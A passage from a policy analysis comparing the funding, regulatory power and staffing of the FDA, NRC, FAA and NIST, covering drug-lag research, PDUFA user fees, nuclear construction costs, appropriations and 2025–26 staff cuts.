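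In *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), an interview in Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter describes three forms of power. Directive power is the ability to give companies orders, for instance about manufacturing. Gatekeeping power comes from the veto over new drugs. Conceptual power is the ability to shape how other people think and work, as with the three-phase system of trials, which regulators around the world have copied.

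The FDA's veto has most of its effect without being used. A company may abandon a promising drug halfway through testing because it expects the agency to reject it, and newspapers rarely report such decisions. The company will need the FDA's approval for its next drug, so it has good reason to protect its reputation. These long relationships can also make reviewers too trusting. Carpenter thinks Merck's reputation for scientific integrity may have helped persuade officials to approve Vioxx despite early warning signs.

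Carpenter offers this account as an alternative to two simpler ones. The drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the FDA's new powers, which is hard to explain if the agency merely served the industry. The FDA also would not have been so flexible about drugs for HIV and cancer if it merely wanted to expand its control.

Marcia Angell, a critic of the drug industry, complained that the book neglects industry's influence on the agency. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the history but calls the book less helpful on what motivates regulators. That criticism has some merit, because concern for reputation can explain both a strict decision and a lenient one, so the theory is hard to test unless someone specifies in advance which audience the agency will try to please. The book's claim about leverage is easier to defend, because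 companies have to plan their trials around what they expect the FDA to accept.

That leverage also depends on the size of the American market. Carpenter expected the leverage to weaken as other countries' markets grew and companies could make a profit without selling in the United States.

NIST has conceptual power, because its methods and reference materials shape how whole industries measure things, but it has no veto. A dissatisfied customer can often go to the national laboratories of Britain or Germany instead, because many countries recognise one another's calibrations. NIST therefore has to stay useful, and unlike the FDA, it is not accused of keeping cures from patients. But few companies would lose money immediately if Congress agreed to the budget cut the administration has requested, so few have an urgent reason to lobby against it.

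### Drug lag

A reputation for vigilance can make a regulator slow. Journalists and politicians can find the victims of a harmful drug that the FDA approved, but patients who would have benefited from a good drug that it delayed usually never know. In the 1970s the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that the agency could find no congressional hearing in its history into a failure to approve a drug. Hearings criticising approvals had been so frequent over the previous ten years that, as Seidman quotes him, the agency had "not even attempted to count them".

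Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what the 1962 law had cost. Drug companies had introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not previously sold) each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962:

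*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* and *P* measure recent prescription sales and spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of drugs that companies have already introduced. The other letters are constants that Peltzman estimated. The equation predicts more new drugs when demand is growing and fewer when the existing stock is large. For the years after 1962 it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the entire difference to the law.

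The loss would not matter if the law had kept out only useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would abandon a useless drug after trying it for a few years. But new drugs from 1960–62 averaged 8.3 per cent of the prescriptions in their part of the market after one year, and the same share after four. He concluded that few of them had been useless. He estimated that consumers lost $300m to $400m a year in benefits from the missing drugs and another $50m from weaker price competition. They saved at most $150m on ineffective drugs, and probably less than half of that. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on the $5bn they spent on drugs.

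Market share is a weak test of whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway and the doctor who chooses the drug does not pay for it. Peltzman also used the American Medical Association's evaluations to class 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, but only 2 of 94 from 1964–70. The fall from 10 per cent to 2 per cent looks like an improvement, though with so few drugs it could be due to chance. Peltzman replied, in effect, that it made little difference, because even his pessimistic estimate of the money wasted before 1962 was much smaller than the benefits of the missing drugs. The article leaves drug safety to a separate study.

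FDA officials answered Peltzman at a Senate hearing in 1973. They correctly pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962, but his equation already allowed for that. They also said that the number of important new drugs had been steady for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson repeatedly asked him to name one valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman mentioned two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but said that his case depended just as much on drugs that nobody had developed. In the mid-1970s, doctors found that practolol could seriously damage patients' eyes, and its manufacturer withdrew it.

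William Wardell, a pharmacologist, made the medical case that Peltzman could not. He compared drugs available in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found that the United States was well behind, a delay that critics called the "drug lag". He judged that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects. Seidman's interviews at the FDA support part of the complaint. A single sceptical official could block heart drugs, and the agency approved no new ones between 1968 and 1972. It then changed its procedures, and in 1974 Wardell told Congress that it had improved markedly.

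In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his equation could not explain. Scientists might have used up the easiest discoveries, for example, or thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious. Both would have affected Britain too, where companies did not have to prove a drug's effectiveness until 1971. Grabowski and his co-authors therefore compared how many new drugs each country's industry produced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that number fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain.

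So drugs were becoming harder to develop in both countries, and American regulation seems to have roughly doubled the effect. In their main analysis, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the 1962 law had multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3. The true figure may be higher, because British companies that wanted to sell in the United States also had to satisfy the FDA, which would have raised their research costs. This is better evidence than Peltzman's that the law raised costs substantially, but it does not show whether the benefits justified the increase.

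The FDA's lag behind Europe has since reversed. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* reports that 71 per cent of the new drugs the FDA approved from 2014 to 2018 reached the American market before any other. For cancer drugs from 2010 to 2019, *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* (Lythgoe and colleagues, 2022) reports a median review time of 200 days at the FDA and 426 days in Europe, including about two months for the European Commission's final decision. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA between 2013 and 2023* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) lists 583 new drugs approved by the FDA and 424 by the European Medicines Agency.

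The FDA became faster than its European counterpart while keeping its veto and its requirement that drugs be proven effective. It hired more reviewers, partly with fees from drug companies, and created quicker routes for important drugs. Much of the old lag therefore probably came from how the agency ran its reviews. But a large part of Peltzman's complaint was about drugs that companies never developed because testing cost too much, and we cannot identify those by comparing two agencies that both have a veto.

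### Faster approvals in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA, then under Marty Makary, tried to speed up reviews further by announcing vouchers for drugs that served national priorities such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. The agency promised to review drugs with vouchers in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 vouchers and 12 approvals, several of them at least eight months faster than normal. The program also raised suspicions that companies were getting special treatment for meeting President Trump's demands, for instance on prices.

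The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the scheme, which the health department denies. Reuters also reported that the FDA's career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in the scheme.

Makary also tried to change the usual standard of proof. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that the FDA would normally accept one good trial with confirming evidence, instead of the two trials it had traditionally expected. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* notes that this changed policy, not law, because Congress had allowed approval on a single trial since 1997. Former officials interviewed for Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, were uneasy about how Prasad and Makary had developed and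 announced the policy.

A policy that an agency's head announces in a medical journal may not outlast their tenure. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* describes how, in July 2026, the FDA disowned some of Makary's other announcements as unofficial. The agency has kept looking for other ways to move faster, including a plan to pair drug companies with research institutions so that medicines reach human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). None of these changes lets a company sell a new drug without the FDA's approval.

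### Did regulation make nuclear power expensive?

Critics make the more serious accusation that the NRC made new reactors too expensive to build. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that ever-tighter rules had quadrupled the cost of a nuclear plant, on top of inflation. A large plant typically cost about $170m in the early 1970s and $1.7bn in 1983, while consumer prices only slightly more than doubled. Cohen cited an engineering firm's estimate that new requirements increased the steel in a plant by 41 per cent and the piping by 50 per cent during the 1970s. Rules that changed during construction raised costs further, because crews had to redo finished work while the owner paid interest on its loans.

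Extra steel and piping on that scale cannot quadruple a plant's cost. Most of the increase must have come from labour, delay and interest, and regulation was only one cause of those. Cohen's argument has the same weakness as Peltzman's, since Cohen blames the regulator for nearly all of the increase that inflation does not explain.

Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, made a more careful comparison in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981). He found that American reactors finished in 1978 cost 142 per cent more, after inflation, than those finished in 1971. Coal plants became 68 per cent more expensive over the same period. Komanoff agreed that safety rules were a major cause, but he thought they were justified because, as the country built more reactors, each one had to become safer to keep the total risk of an accident from growing.

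Other countries also license and inspect reactors, and their experience suggests that costs need not rise so steeply. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It reports much milder cost increases in many places outside the United States, and falling costs in South Korea. In reply, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected to the inclusion of early experimental reactors. They also argued that the figures hide the cost of delay because they leave out interest during construction. This second objection is important because delay is one of the main ways a regulator can raise costs.

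Eash-Gates and colleagues itemized the costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020). More than half of the increase in American costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. On recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. These figures do not fully separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management, because some of the supervision exists to satisfy the NRC's quality rules.

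The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had a budget of about $14bn when the NRC licensed them in 2012, and had cost more than $30bn when the second opened in 2024. Much of the overrun came from unfinished designs, construction mistakes and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse, problems that quicker licensing would not have prevented.

The NRC is nevertheless getting faster. In December 2025, its staff finished the safety review for a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27. A May 2025 executive order sets an 18-month limit on reviews of new reactors. If most of a reactor's cost comes from the years of construction, stable rules during that time would probably save more money than a faster permit decision.

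## Fees, earmarked taxes and annual appropriations

Drug companies paid for many of the reviewers who helped the FDA catch up with Europe. Reactor owners pay for most of the NRC's budget and air travellers for most of the FAA's, while NIST depends mainly on general taxation. Fees and earmarked taxes change who pays and who objects to cuts, but Congress still has to approve an appropriation for each of the four agencies, usually for one year at a time.

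### Drug companies and the FDA

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). That year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). The American Action Forum, a think tank, describes the act as a bargain in which companies paid fees and the FDA promised to meet performance goals.

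In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), companies paid the FDA $4.3m for each application with clinical data and an annual fee of just over $400,000 for each approved product, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. A company pays the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Approval adds a product to the list that incurs annual fees, but it does not raise the agency's income, because the law fixes the total that the FDA should collect and then divides it among the payers. According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, 80 per cent of the total comes from annual fees and 20 per cent from applications. A year with few applications therefore reduces the agency's income only a little.

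The law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter", which lists what the agency will do with the money and how fast it will work. Congress then renews the law, setting a starting amount and a formula that raises it for inflation and extra work. It has done so six times, most recently in 2022.

The main goals are deadlines. The FDA aims to decide 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority applications, which are for drugs that could be a major improvement, within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the clock starts after a 60-day initial check, so companies wait about twelve months for a standard decision and eight for a priority one. The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving a drug or turning it down. Preliminary FDA figures for applications filed in fiscal 2024 show that it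 approved 76 per cent of priority applications and 68 per cent of standard ones in the first round of review.

Drug companies did not want their fees to replace public money, so the law sets three conditions. The FDA's appropriation for salaries and expenses must be at least as large as in 1997, and the agency must spend at least as much appropriated money on drug review as it did that year, with both amounts adjusted for inflation. The year's appropriation act must also state how much the FDA may collect in fees.

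The FDA easily met the two spending minimums in 2025. Its appropriation for salaries and expenses was $3,522m, against a minimum of $1,594m, and it spent $399m of public money on drug review, against a minimum of $288m. Congress could have cut the salaries and expenses appropriation by more than half and still met the minimum. The conditions prevent fees from replacing public money entirely, but fees have still supplied nearly all the growth.

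Fees supplied $3,641m of the FDA's $7,069m budget in fiscal 2026, or 52 per cent, and 73 per cent of the budget for its human drugs programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Public money for the drugs programme was slightly lower in 2026 than in 2021 ($685m against $689m), while fees rose by 39 per cent. The food programme, by contrast, got $13m of its $1,185m from fees. Grocery companies do not need the FDA's approval to sell most foods, so the agency has no obvious point at which to charge them, and they have little to gain from a faster agency.

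When Congress cuts the appropriation, some parts of the FDA therefore suffer much more than others, because the agency still has to keep public spending on drug review above the minimum. In 2025, when the House proposed a budget for the following year, worried FDA staff told the trade publication Pink Sheet that the agency might have to cut work without fee funding to protect fee-funded work (*US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*).

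A reserve gives drug review further protection. The law requires the FDA to keep enough fee money for 10 to 14 weeks of work, and at the end of fiscal 2025 it carried $414m forward. During a government shutdown, the FDA can use this money to keep reviewing the applications it already has. But it cannot collect the new year's fees without an appropriation act, so during the 43-day shutdown in the autumn of 2025 it could not accept new applications that required a fee. Money also does not guarantee staff. The 2025 fee formula included funds for extra reviewers, but by the end of the year the FDA's main drug centre had filled one of the four posts created with that money.

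The FDA's authority to collect these fees expires in September 2027. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032. Companies would pay half the usual application fee if their evidence included an early-stage trial in the United States, and only American companies could claim the small-business exemption. Because Congress must renew the fees every five years, politicians have a regular chance to add provisions like these, which have little to do with the cost of reviewing a drug.

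The renewal is still likely to pass. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, some of whose members pay the fees, has urged Congress to act well before the deadline. An FDA official does not expect the November elections to make much difference, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*. Patients' and consumers' groups have less influence on the terms. By April, the FDA was presenting them with a proposed agreement. An FDA (2026) summary of a meeting that month records that consumer groups welcomed some of the proposals on patient safety but were concerned about transparency, public health outcomes and researchers' access to data.

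### Do review deadlines make drugs less safe?

A reviewer who is running out of time may approve a doubtful drug. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for signs of this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008). They found that the FDA approved an unusually large number of drugs in the last two months before a PDUFA deadline. They then compared what happened to these drugs with what happened to similar drugs approved at other times.

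| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The effects look large, but the intervals are very wide because few drugs run into such problems. The data are almost as compatible with an effect close to 1, meaning no difference, as with an enormous one. Companies also stop selling particular tablets or doses for commercial reasons, so the most precise of the three results is the least informative about safety.

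FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the association was no longer statistically significant once these were corrected. Carpenter and his co-authors defended their conclusion. In 2012, a longer analysis by Carpenter and a different team again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems.

Difficult cases could explain part of the pattern, because reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early but will probably use all the available time on a doubtful one. However, the comparison group also included drugs that the FDA approved after missing a deadline, and many of those must have been difficult too. The deadlines probably did cause some bad decisions, but nobody has measured the effect well.

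Even so, faster reviews may have done more good than harm. Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Industry Funding of the FDA*, found that the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons did not differ significantly before and after the 1992 law. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved well over 100,000 years of life, and possibly 310,000. They estimated that drugs that later proved unsafe had cost no more than 56,000 years, even when they counted all the harm from drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn against it.

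Their estimate of the benefits is less cautious and has the same weakness as Peltzman's, because it infers a drug's value largely from its sales. Counting only withdrawn drugs also misses harm from drugs that stayed on the market. *The Risk We Bear* (2008), by the economist Mary Olson, covered some of that harm and linked shorter reviews to more reports of serious side effects. Grabowski and Wang used similar data that same year and found no clear link.

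These results are compatible, because cutting a review from 29 months to 12 can help many patients even if reviewers make some poor decisions in the last few weeks before a deadline. An agency could keep most of the benefit by making deadlines easier to extend. The FDA can already add three months when a company submits important new data, and the terms proposed for 2028 would allow one extension when inspectors find problems at a factory.

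All of this research concerns deadlines, which Congress could set without charging fees, so it shows little about whether companies' money itself makes reviewers more lenient. The clearest distortion came from restrictions on how the FDA could spend the fees. Until 2002 it could not use them to monitor drugs already on sale, so the money made approvals faster without improving the search for side effects. Congress then allowed limited spending on monitoring, and removed most of the remaining restrictions in 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx.

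### Reactor owners and the NRC

The NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. In the late 1980s it had to recover less than half. A 1990 law raised the share to nearly all, mainly to reduce the federal deficit. Reactor owners objected that they were paying for work that did not benefit them, such as help for foreign regulators, and between 2001 and 2005 Congress lowered the target in steps to 90 per cent.

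The NRC charges companies a little over $300 for each hour its staff spend reviewing their applications or inspecting their plants. It also divides most of the costs it cannot assign to one company, such as research and writing rules, equally among the operating reactors. This yearly fee is a bit more than $5m per reactor and brings in most of the money.

Congress sets the NRC's total budget each year, and the NRC sets fees to recover nearly all of it. If Congress cut the budget by $100m, the fees would fall by nearly as much and taxpayers would save very little. A politician looking for savings therefore has little reason to cut the NRC's budget. Reactor owners do have a reason to press for a smaller agency, and the bills they pay help them follow its spending closely.

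The arrangement works badly when the number of payers falls. The United States had 104 operating reactors in 2012. By 2024, after thirteen closures and three openings, it had 94. If the shared costs *F* stay the same and *N* reactors divide them equally, each pays *F*/*N*, so the fee rises by a factor of

(*F*/94) ÷ (*F*/104) = 104/94 ≈ 1.11

or about 11 per cent. With shared costs of $500m, for example, each reactor's bill would go from $4.81m to $5.32m.

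The fee is too small to set off a cycle in which higher fees close reactors and the closures raise fees again. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces roughly 8 million megawatt-hours a year, worth about $240m at $30 each, and the extra $0.5m is about 0.2 per cent of that. Cheap natural gas did far more to close American reactors. The fee increase had a greater effect on politics, because owners could point out that their bills were rising while the industry shrank.

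The bill was also high because the NRC had hired several hundred people in the late 2000s, when utilities were planning many new reactors. Most were never built, and the owners of existing reactors had to cover the costs until the agency shrank. It began a programme of cuts in the mid-2010s.

Congress changed the fee rules in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019. The NRC must now recover nearly all of its budget through fees, except for certain activities that taxpayers fund. One of these is writing rules for advanced reactors, so the owners of old plants no longer pay for rules that new competitors need. The law also limits the yearly fee for a reactor, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level plus inflation. If more reactors close, the NRC will have to cut its costs or ask Congress for more public money.

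The NRC's hourly billing is hardest on a company with an unfamiliar design, because staff need longer to understand the design and the company has no reactor earning money yet. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors, who have paid less than half the normal rate since October 2025. After these changes, fees cover about 85 per cent of the NRC's budget.

The NRC charges applicants by the hour, but slow reviews do not increase its budget because the total is fixed. Each extra hour billed to an applicant reduces the amount that operating reactors have to share. The applicant still bears the cost of the delay, and until recently the agency faced no obvious consequence for it.

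### Air travellers and the FAA

The FAA gets most of its money from taxes on flying. Since 1970 these have gone into the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, which can pay only for aviation. Passengers pay 7.5 per cent of a domestic fare and a few dollars for each flight, and other taxes apply to international travel, air cargo and fuel. General taxation covers the rest of the budget.

Congress sets the tax rates in law, authorises the taxes for a few years at a time, and still decides each year how much the FAA may take from the fund. The authorisation and the yearly appropriation can each lapse, with different results.

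The FAA's authorisation lapsed on 23 July 2011. Congress had extended it twenty times since 2007 without agreeing on a longer law, and the next extension failed in a dispute over subsidies for rural airports and rules for union elections. For two weeks the government could not collect most aviation taxes, losing about $30m a day. The FAA sent nearly 4,000 employees home and stopped construction at airports across the country. Many airlines raised their fares by the amount of the missing tax and kept the money. Air traffic controllers stayed at work because a separate appropriation still covered their pay.

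In the autumn of 2025 the FAA's appropriation lapsed while the aviation taxes continued. Controllers had to work without pay, and as more of them stayed away, the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 large airports. The FAA could not pay controllers from the trust fund because nobody had legal authority to spend it on salaries.

Revenue also falls when people stop flying. In 2020 Congress suspended the ticket taxes for nine months to help airlines through the pandemic, and then moved $14bn of general taxation into the fund. The fund loses money too when an airline lowers its fares and charges for checked bags instead, because the 7.5 per cent tax applies to fares but not to most checked-bag fees.

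Unlike fees, the tax is spread over hundreds of millions of tickets, so no single manufacturer or airline can threaten the FAA's income by closing or complaining. But the revenue depends very little on how much safety regulation the FAA has to do. A manufacturer pays almost nothing when it applies for a type certificate, so a rush of new designs brings more work without more money. Congress has repeatedly barred the FAA from introducing new fees. This adds to the pressure to let companies' own employees do the checks.

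### Taxpayers and NIST

NIST sells calibrations and reference materials and does some research that other agencies pay for, but most of its money comes from its yearly appropriation. The American AI centre it houses is also funded mostly this way. The totals have varied widely since 2024. The table breaks them down, in millions of dollars, using figures from Gates and Szakal and, for 2024, NIST (2026).

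| | 2024 enacted | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | 2027 House markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 303.0 | 0.0 | 663.2 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Total | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

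NIST's total budget rose by 60 per cent between 2025 and 2026, but money for its laboratories fell by $13m. Nearly all the increase went to projects that members of Congress had chosen, which pass through the budget but do little to keep NIST's scientists employed.

The House markup for 2027 would give NIST $446m more than the administration requested, but its laboratories would get $3.8m less. The House would spend the extra money on outside projects and on keeping the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which the administration wants to stop funding. Few voters would notice if the laboratories' measurements became slightly less accurate, but the partnership advises small manufacturers through centres in every state, so every member of Congress has constituents who would notice if it closed.

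Within the laboratories, the administration has protected the services that customers use directly. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* would keep $80m for calibrations and other measurement services and give more money to AI. The largest cut, $53m, would take about a fifth of the budget for the research behind the measurements but leave its 886 posts in place. Scientists without money for equipment can continue existing work for a while, but they will have trouble developing new standards. NIST's programme for core metrology (the science of measurement) and measurement services had already shrunk from 1,308 posts in 2025 to 1,188 in 2026.

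The final figure for 2027 was still undecided in early December 2026, two months into the budget year. The Senate's appropriations committee published its own drafts on 12 November, after what McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, calls a long delay. The committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives NIST $1.1bn, a rounded total with no separate figure for the laboratories. Temporary funding was due to end on 11 December. Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that senators expected another temporary measure, lasting until February or March.

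Such measures generally hold spending at existing levels. They would spare NIST the proposed cuts for a few months, but its managers cannot plan multi-year projects or safely promise anyone a job without knowing the budget. The same uncertainty affects the taxpayer-funded half of the FDA's budget. The FDA can fall back on fees and a reserve for drug review, but NIST has nothing comparable for its basic research.

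### The four designs compared

In this table, stability means steady income through a quiet period, independence means freedom from pressure by whoever controls the money, and fit means income that rises and falls with the agency's work.

| Design | Stability | Independence | Fit to workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA: company fees plus appropriations | Strong for drug review, which has a reserve; weaker for food. Fees need renewal every five years | Mixed. Companies negotiate the deadlines, but a decision on one drug does not change the FDA's total income | Good for drug review, since the formula allows for extra work; poor where there are no fees |
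| NRC: fees that recover most of the budget | Strong, because cuts save taxpayers little; weaker if many reactors close | Mixed. Congress sets the total, and owners press for a smaller agency | Good for individual reviews; poor for shared costs, which do not fall when reactors close |
| FAA: earmarked taxes on flying | Good in normal years; poor when travel collapses or Congress misses a deadline | Strong towards any one company; weak towards Congress | Fair for air traffic control; poor for certifying new designs |
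| NIST: annual appropriations | Weak. Laboratory funding held nearly steady from 2024 to 2026, but a single vote could cut it by 14 per cent | Strong towards industry; weak towards Congress and the White House | Poor. More demand for better measurements brings no automatic increase |

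## Keeping experts in government and delegating checks to industry

An agency with a secure income can still struggle to hire, because drug companies, aircraft makers and reactor owners want the same people and can usually pay them more. Some agencies have won permission to raise salaries, or offer scientists research that a company would not fund. The FAA has relied more on letting industry's own experts do much of the checking.

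### Special pay at the FDA

In 2007 an internal FDA working group found that turnover in key scientific areas was twice as high as at other government agencies. It concluded that the FDA no longer had the scientific capacity to do its job. According to *FDA Workforce* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, salaries in ten of the FDA's most important occupations were still at least 20 per cent below the private-sector average in 2018.

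Turnover weakens an agency even after it fills its vacancies, because a new scientist at the FDA can take one to three years to learn the job. If it takes two years, an agency that replaces 5 per cent of its scientists each year has about a tenth of them still learning at any time, and one that replaces 10 per cent has about a fifth.

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 let the FDA approach candidates for medical-product jobs without advertising publicly, and pay them more. The FDA began using the power in February 2018. By 2021 a senior specialist in Washington could earn up to $235,553 under the act, against $172,500 on the ordinary scale, and a few executives could earn up to $400,000. The agency could also write its own job descriptions. Under the ordinary rules, having taken too few undergraduate chemistry courses might disqualify a pharmacologist with a relevant doctorate.

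By October 2021 the FDA had 1,150 people on the new scale, about 6 per cent of its workforce and three times as many as a year earlier. Most of them already worked there, so the agency was mainly using the act to keep people. Retention improved after 2018, but officials told GAO that the pandemic and home working may have helped, and the FDA had no measurements that could separate the causes. The new salaries remained below industry's. A supervising regulatory lawyer at the midpoint of one pay band earned 10 per cent less than the market rate, and the gap was wider in the higher bands.

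The act created some problems inside the agency. It does not cover offices that work only on food or tobacco. The centre for vaccines and other biological products used it sparingly because managers worried about affording the higher salaries in later years. Government Executive (2022) also reported a complaint that uneven use of the act made some centres suspect others of poaching their staff.

Congress had also let the health department hire up to 2,000 senior biomedical scientists at up to $400,000 a year. *GAO finds HHS not using new authority for hiring top scientists* (Mezher, 2020) reports that the department had not used this authority more than three years later. Permission to pay more achieves little if an agency lacks the budget or personnel staff to use it. A workforce plan also helps, but the FDA's last agency-wide plan ended in 2012, and the officials GAO interviewed did not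 know it had existed.

Other agencies have their own exceptions. Since 1988, NIST has used broad pay bands and tied rises to performance. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 made it easier for the NRC to recruit specialists and pay them more.

### Research posts and outside advisers

For many scientists, NIST's main attraction is the research. Four of its physicists won Nobel Prizes between 1997 and 2012, for work such as cooling atoms with lasers, which helped improve atomic clocks. One of them, Eric Cornell, arrived in 1990 as a postdoctoral researcher at JILA, an institute that NIST runs with the University of Colorado, and took a job with NIST two years later. NIST also offers two-year research posts to people with new doctorates. Such posts let the agency assess scientists before hiring them permanently, and let the scientists get to know the work before comparing salaries.

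The research cut the administration has requested for 2027 could therefore lead staff to leave NIST, even though it would eliminate no jobs. The scientists with the best offers from companies would probably leave first.

The law that created the NRC also gave it a research office. The office works with national laboratories to build computer models of reactor accidents and check them against experiments. For instance, NRC staff can calculate how quickly fuel would overheat after a pipe broke and compare their answer with the company's. Without their own models, they would have to rely much more on the company's calculation.

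Advisory committees bring in experts who wouldn't take a government job. The law has required the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards since 1957. In May 2025 the president issued an executive order directing the NRC to reduce the committee to the legal minimum, so the law kept the committee in place but didn't prevent cuts to it.

The FDA asks outside doctors and statisticians for advice on difficult drugs but can ignore it. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers voted against accepting the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, as proof that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three advisers resigned. Outside advisers can make a doubtful decision more visible, but they meet for only a few days a year and depend on agency staff for the right evidence and questions.

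### The staff losses of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration shrank the civil service by roughly a tenth through dismissals and offers of paid resignation. The FDA had the largest announced cut of the four agencies, about 3,500 jobs from a staff of just under 20,000. The health department exempted reviewers and inspectors but dismissed many of the people who supported them, including those who arranged inspectors' travel. The FDA later called some of them back.

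The NRC had lost nearly 200 of its roughly 2,900 staff by August 2025, and acting appointees held almost half of its senior posts. The FAA dismissed about 400 probationary employees, and well over a thousand others accepted offers to leave, although the administration exempted air traffic controllers. NIST dismissed 73 probationary staff, in addition to the posts its measurement programme lost between 2025 and 2026.

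Across the government, experienced managers left at a higher rate than other staff. The Partnership for Public Service's *Expertise replaced* reports that the number of career senior executives fell by nearly 30 per cent. It also reports that the FDA told staff scientists to withdraw peer-reviewed studies that had found no significant safety concerns about vaccines for COVID-19 and shingles. Freedom to publish is one advantage a government laboratory can have over a company's, so orders like this could make recruitment harder even if pay improves.

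The losses have had little visible effect on the agencies' main output. The FDA approved 46 drugs with new active ingredients in 2025, compared with 50 the year before, and the NRC's staff finished the TerraPower review nine months early. Some decisions have been delayed. In June 2025 the FDA told KalVista, a small drug company, that the agency would miss its deadline for deciding on a drug for a rare swelling disorder because of a heavy workload and limited resources. It approved the drug less than a month late.

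These figures cover too short a period to be very reassuring. An agency that loses staff can keep its reviews on time for a while by neglecting training, research and the monitoring of products already in use. If replacements need up to three years to learn the job, the losses of 2025 will still affect the agencies well after 2026.

### How the FAA delegates its checks

Delegation means letting a company's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. Under its older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, called designees, who worked for a manufacturer but answered to FAA staff when they checked its designs. From 1956 the agency also gave some of its powers to whole organisations. In 2005 it combined these schemes into the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and by November 2009 every delegated organisation had to use it.

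Under an ODA, the company sets up and supervises a unit of employees who act for the FAA. The FAA approves and audits the unit's procedures, so its own staff spend less time checking engineering and more time checking whether the company has a good system for checking it. Judging that system is a different skill, and many of the FAA's engineers had little training in it.

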